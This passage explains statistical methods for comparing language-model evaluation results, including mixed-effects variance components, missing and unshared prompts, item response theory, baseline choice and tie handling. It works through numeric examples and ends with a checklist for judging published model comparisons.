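*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fits a crossed model to the scores of seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. The factors are benchmarks and languages instead of prompts, but the same formulas apply. The crossed model accounts for each benchmark's average difficulty and measured features of the languages, then divides the remaining variance among the other sources.

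| Source | Understanding, 9 benchmarks | Reasoning, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark-by-model interaction | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model-by-language interaction | 6.9% | 9.4% |

On understanding tasks, a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between model and benchmark had a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the models' overall ability. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each reasoning benchmark separately.

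If the six reasoning benchmarks are a sample of possible ones, the paired formula gives the difference between two models' averages a standard error of 11.9 × √(2/6) = 6.9 points from the interaction alone. The true differences between two models' overall abilities have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so six benchmarks are too few to rank most pairs reliably. For the nine understanding benchmarks, the standard error is 2.9 points and the standard deviation is 21 points. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven models.

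### When some answers are missing

Mixed-effects models don't need complete data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated scores at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001. Larger gaps can be more serious, especially if the policies share few prompts.

Suppose A and B each answer 200 prompts but share only 20. With the variances from the earlier example, the mixed-effects model gives three-quarters of the weight to the 180 prompts that each policy answered alone. The standard error is 0.112, only slightly lower than it would be with no shared prompts. If B's separate prompts are one point easier on average than A's, the estimate is also biased by 0.75 points in B's favour. A random effect for prompts therefore does not, on its own, remove confounding from prompt difficulty.

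Treating the prompts as fixed effects removes this bias because the comparison then uses only the 20 shared prompts, but the standard error doubles to 0.224.

Two policies that share no prompts can still be compared through other policies that answered both sets. Suppose A and B share no prompts, but five other policies answer all 400. Subtracting the five policies' average score on each prompt from A's or B's score removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. The resulting standard error is 0.077, close to the 0.071 from 200 shared prompts.

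No adjustment can safely compare policies whose prompts may differ in difficulty unless shared prompts link those policies. Dropping answers because they were bad, for example because the policy timed out, is also unsafe. The software will still produce an estimate in both cases, so analysts should first count how many prompts each pair of policies shares and find out why any answers are missing.

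### Objections to the model

With one answer per policy and prompt, and one score per answer, the data can't separate the interaction from error. In the earlier example, they would give only the sum of the two variances, 0.5. That is enough to calculate the current standard error of 0.071, but not to predict how much repeated answers would help. Ten answers per prompt would lower the standard error to 0.022 if the 0.5 were all error, but would leave it unchanged if the 0.5 were all interaction.

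Published variance components can therefore be misleading. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that the leftover variance in its main model includes interactions as well as noise between repeats. By contrast, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) labels its leftover variance as disagreement between models about particular texts, although that variance would also include random scoring error.

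Two answers per prompt from each policy are enough to separate the components. The variation between a policy's answers to the same prompt gives the error variance, and the analyst subtracts its contribution from the variance of the prompt-level differences. For example, if each policy has a prompt-level variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.3, differences between two-answer averages have a variance of 0.7. Subtracting the 0.3 due to error leaves 0.4, or 0.2 for each policy. Wang found that without this correction, estimates of data noise from five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

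Another objection to the mixed-effects model is that it adds effects together and usually assumes one interaction variance for all policies. Two versions of the same policy will probably do badly on the same prompts, while policies from different developers may not. A single variance then makes the error bars too wide for the similar pair and too narrow for the dissimilar one. Calculating a separate paired standard error for each pair avoids this. Judges' effects may not be additive either. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the weakest model more than a point below the panel's average, but were less harsh on each other's answers.

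Ordinal ratings cause a different problem, because the step from 4 to 5 may not be worth the same as the step from 3 to 4. Suppose half of policy A's answers receive a 5 and half a 2, while 60% of policy B's receive a 4 and 40% a 3. B has the higher mean, 3.6 to 3.5. If the top grade were worth 6 instead of 5, A's mean would rise to 4.0 and A would lead. Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal mixed model, which uses thresholds like those in the graded-response model. If the ordinal model ranks the policies differently, the ranking depends on how the analyst spaces the grades.

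Finally, few tests draw their prompts at random from a defined population. Developers write some prompts, collect others and discard those that seem too easy. The standard error then describes how the result might vary if they built another test in the same way, but not how far the test differs from what users ask. Variance estimates can also depend mostly on what is included. In an analysis of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Messing excluded one wording of the instructions because it didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

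## Choosing a method and checking a reported comparison

The methods described so far can produce different winners from the same scores. In an example with only six prompts, readers can check each result by hand and see which disagreements a correction can resolve.

### Six prompts scored several ways

A scorer grades answers out of ten. The baseline model answered all six prompts, but policies A and B answered only four each.

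| Prompt | Baseline | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8 | – | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7 | – | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | – |

Judging by the baseline's scores, prompts 1 to 3 are easy and prompts 4 to 6 are hard. A answered one easy prompt and three hard ones, while B answered three easy prompts and one hard one.

| Method | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
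| Raw average | 5.5 | 7.25 | B leads by 1.75 |
| Win rate against the baseline | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Average difference from the baseline | 1.0 | 0.5 | A leads by 0.5 |
| Average on the shared prompts, 1 and 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A leads by 0.5 |
| Additive model (baseline = 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | A leads by 0.5 |

B has the higher raw average only because its prompts were easier. The baseline averaged 6.75 on B's prompts and 4.5 on A's. The win rates can't separate the policies because both beat the baseline every time. The other three methods agree because A scored exactly 1 point above the baseline on every prompt it answered, and B scored exactly 0.5 above.

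Item response theory fails here. If a score of 5 or more counts as a pass, every model that answered prompts 1 to 3 passed, and every model that answered prompts 5 and 6 failed. The Rasch model's best-fitting difficulties for these prompts are therefore infinite. On prompt 4, A passed while B and the baseline failed, so A's best-fitting ability is infinitely far above theirs.

A prior would make the estimates finite, but in this example the choice of prior would also determine which model leads. If the prior keeps all the difficulties nearly equal, B leads because it passed three prompts out of four and A passed only two. If the prior lets the difficulties vary widely, A leads because it passed the only prompt on which their results differed.

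### Why the intended use has to decide

Now suppose B scored 6 on prompt 4 instead of 4.5, and nothing else changed.

| Method | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 5.5 | 7.625 | B leads by 2.125 |
| Win rate against the baseline | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Average difference from the baseline | 1.0 | 0.875 | A leads by 0.125 |
| Additive model (baseline = 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| Average on the shared prompts, 1 and 4 | 7.0 | 7.25 | B leads by 0.25 |

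The three methods agreed before, but now they give three different results. Policy A is still half a point better on prompt 1, but policy B is a full point better on prompt 4, so the gap between them now varies by prompt.

Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, uses a simple test for this problem. It takes two prompts that both policies answered and subtracts the gap on one from the gap on the other:

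[s(A, 1) − s(B, 1)] − [s(A, 4) − s(B, 4)].

If policy and prompt effects simply add, the result is zero apart from chance error. The original scores give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the new ones give 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Error in a single score could also produce a large value, so an analyst should repeat the test on many pairs of prompts.

The methods disagree because they weight the prompts differently. B's average difference from the baseline is computed mostly on easy prompts, and A's mostly on hard ones. The shared-prompt average gives equal weight to one easy prompt and one hard one. Neither weighting is based on what users will ask.

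Suppose that prompts 1 to 3 represent the easy requests users make, and prompts 4 to 6 the hard ones. A is 1 point above the baseline on both kinds. B is 0.5 above it on easy prompts and 2 above it on hard ones. If a share h of users' requests are hard, then

B's lead over A = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 2 × h − 1 = 1.5h − 0.5.

B is better if more than a third of the requests are hard. With 20% hard requests, A leads by 0.2, and with 60%, B leads by 0.4. The scores contain no information about h, so no statistical correction can supply it. (B's whole record on hard prompts is also a single answer, so anyone who expects mostly hard requests should collect more answers before choosing B.)

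Rankings from votes depend on similar choices. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted strengths are only the best approximation for one distribution of prompts and one weighting of model pairs. The paper gives every pair equal weight. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also reweights Arena votes, so that frequently sampled pairs don't dominate.

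Even with the prompts and weights settled, "best" can have several meanings. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, distinguish a model's average Bradley–Terry strength from its average probability of beating the other models. A third measure, rank centrality, is the share of time an imaginary rater would spend on each model if they kept switching between models, usually towards the better one. These measures can disagree about which model is best, as in the earlier example where A had the higher average strength but won less than half the time.

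### Studies that compare methods on the same data

Most methods give nearly the same ranking when every model has answered every prompt many times, as in the comparison of 72 methods by Hariri and colleagues described earlier. With one attempt per question instead of 80, even the best method for each test ordered about 13 to 21 of the 190 model pairs differently from the full accuracy ranking, so collecting more answers would have helped more than switching to a better method.

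The same experiment shows that a stable ranking can still be inaccurate. On the four tests combined, one voting rule was the most consistent. Its single-attempt rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.892 with its own full-data ranking, but only 0.807 with the full-data accuracy ranking. Single-attempt rankings by plain accuracy had a τ of 0.865 with that same accuracy ranking.

NIST reports that the mixed-effects models described earlier, which narrowed the error bars, gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages.

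#### Missing answers and different judges

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, compared plain averages with item response theory on a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta. They tested 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model at a particular reasoning setting, and five judges graded the answers. Their version of the two-parameter model converts each score to log-odds and adds a term for the judge:

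score in log-odds = a × (θ − b) + judge's leniency + error.

The resulting abilities correlated at about 0.99 with the plain averages. In the example Patel and colleagues highlight, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. Counting those failures as zeros put the highest setting below the next-highest, while treating them as missing put it above.

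They call the second order correct, but the two abilities were 1.227 and 1.214, each with a margin of about 0.05, so the data don't show which is higher. Excusing the failures makes sense for measuring what a model can do when the software works, but not for measuring how well it serves customers, since a failure leaves them without an answer.

The correction for judges made a clearer difference. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Changing the judge could shift the estimated abilities by as much as 0.36 without the correction, but by at most 0.06 with it, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3. The correction covers only those five judges, and a new judge would first have to grade the same answers.

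#### Filling in missing scores

Robertson hid about two-thirds of the scores for 30 sources of summaries on 200 items, then tested how well several methods predicted the hidden scores and recovered the ranking.

| Method | Prediction error | Rank correlation with fuller data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.121 | 0.971 |
| Rasch model | 0.123 | 0.964 |
| Filling gaps with averages, then simplifying the table | 0.172 | 0.923 |
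| Flexible factor model | 0.196 | 0.983 |

The additive and Rasch models performed almost identically. The factor model made the worst predictions but had the highest rank correlation, so a researcher who needs a ranking shouldn't choose a method by prediction error alone. The differences among the three highest correlations are too small to show which method ranks best. The scores measured how well a judge could tell whether two answers came from the same source, rather than ordinary preferences.

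Estimates of missing scores can be biased as well as imprecise. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts missing scores from patterns in the observed ones, then uses held-out scores to correct the bias. On five datasets, it had lower error than the same predictions without the correction.

Why results are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Kang simulated 150 combinations of missing data and spread in difficulty. In the worst case, with 70% of results missing, plain averages had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order if results were missing at random, but only 0.24 if what was missing depended on difficulty. Item response theory stayed above 0.99, although the simulated data again came from the formula that item response theory assumes.

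Kang recommends plain averages when more than 95% of the results are present and the items are similar in difficulty. Otherwise, Kang recommends using item response theory and reporting both rankings. In Kang's simulations, every system had results on at least two items, and every item had results from at least three systems. The six-prompt example does not meet the second minimum because only two models answered prompts 2, 3, 5 and 6.

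#### More prompts with a poor baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether extra prompts could make up for using a single baseline instead of comparing all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 600 prompts, rankings from the average baseline agreed with human votes almost as well as the all-pairs ranking did. Rankings from the o3 baseline agreed much less well, even with all 750 prompts.

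None of these studies uses the same set of human preferences to compare baseline differences, additive models, item response theory and centring. The recommendations below therefore rest partly on what each method assumes.

### Which method suits which decision

| Decision | Design | Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking policies | Few models, same prompts | Differences on each prompt, for every pair | The prompts match the intended use | The leader changes between categories |
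| Ranking policies | Few models, some shared prompts | Shared prompts, with an additive model as a check | The gap is the same on shared and other prompts | The two methods disagree, or Robertson's test gives values far from zero |
| Ranking policies | Few models, no shared prompts, one baseline | Average difference from the baseline | The baseline is equally good on both sets of prompts | A second baseline gives a different order |
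| Ranking policies | Many models, same prompts | Plain averages, or a mid-ranked baseline if the scorer can only compare answers | The scorer favours no policy | Win rates near 0% or 100%, or errors that differ between policies |
| Ranking policies | Many models, different prompts | Additive or item response model with priors | Enough overlap, and one ability per model | The order changes with the prior, or hidden results are poorly predicted |
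| Choosing one answer | Several answers to one prompt | Raw scores or direct comparisons | The scorer can rank answers to the same prompt | Top-1 accuracy near chance, or many ties for first place |
| Filtering a pool | Answers to many prompts | Raw scores, checked against human labels | A score means the same on every prompt | Selected answers have lower human ratings than those another method selects |
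| Tracking models over time | Changing models, prompts or judges | Frozen reference models and a correction for each judge | Changes in standards affect all models equally | The frozen models drift apart, or lose to every new model |

Researchers who need only particular comparisons, such as a new method against the standard one, can report a win rate for each pair instead of ranking every model. For filtering, raw scores are a better default than centred ones because centring lowered the quality of the selected answers in most of the tests described earlier.

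### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Who chose the prompts, and for what use? NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to state their purpose before running a test and to check that its difficulty suits that purpose. If a developer chose the prompts after seeing the answers, the developer may also have chosen the winner.

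2. Did every model answer every prompt? A report should give the number of missing answers for each model and the reasons for them. If 2% of one model's answers are missing on a 100-point scale, counting them as 0 or as 100 changes its average by at most 2 points. A lead larger than that is safe, provided the other model's answers are complete.

3. Did the same scorer grade every model, and what settings did the models use? NAAIMES says scoring should always be comparable, but allows different prompts or settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The settings can matter a great deal. In the data from Patel and colleagues, several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 in ability between their lowest and highest reasoning settings, as much as the gap between some competing model families.

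4. Which model was the baseline, and how strong is it compared with the others? Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend reporting how often the baseline gives two policies different verdicts. If the report omits this, win rates close to 0% or 100% are a warning sign.

5. How did the analysts count ties? *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives each model half a win before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, but other analysts drop ties. Suppose that against the same baseline A has 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, and B has 65 wins and 35 losses. Counting ties as half gives A 60% and B 65%. Dropping them gives A 75% and B 65%, so the order reverses.

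6. What did the analysts resample or treat as independent? It should be whole prompts or groups of related prompts, not separate answers or judgments. Patel and colleagues give most abilities a margin of 0.05, using a formula that treats five judges' grades of the same answers as separate evidence. But when they estimated each ability from 615 public problems and again from 205 private ones, the two estimates typically differed by 0.13. If the margin were right, a typical difference would be about 0.04, so the published intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about new problems.

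7. Does the order hold in every category of prompt? The report should give the number of prompts and an interval for each category. If the leader changes, readers can weight the categories by their own use, as in the six-prompt example.

8. Did the analysts choose the corrections after seeing the results? With the altered scores above, they could report a win for A, a win for B or a tie, and describe a reasonable method for each. If two policies are equally good, trying five methods at the 5% level and reporting any significant result would name a false winner about 23% of the time if the methods' errors were unrelated, though less often when they share data. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a protocol to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A dated analysis plan, the raw scores and the results of every method tried would let readers check whether the winner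 depends on the correction.
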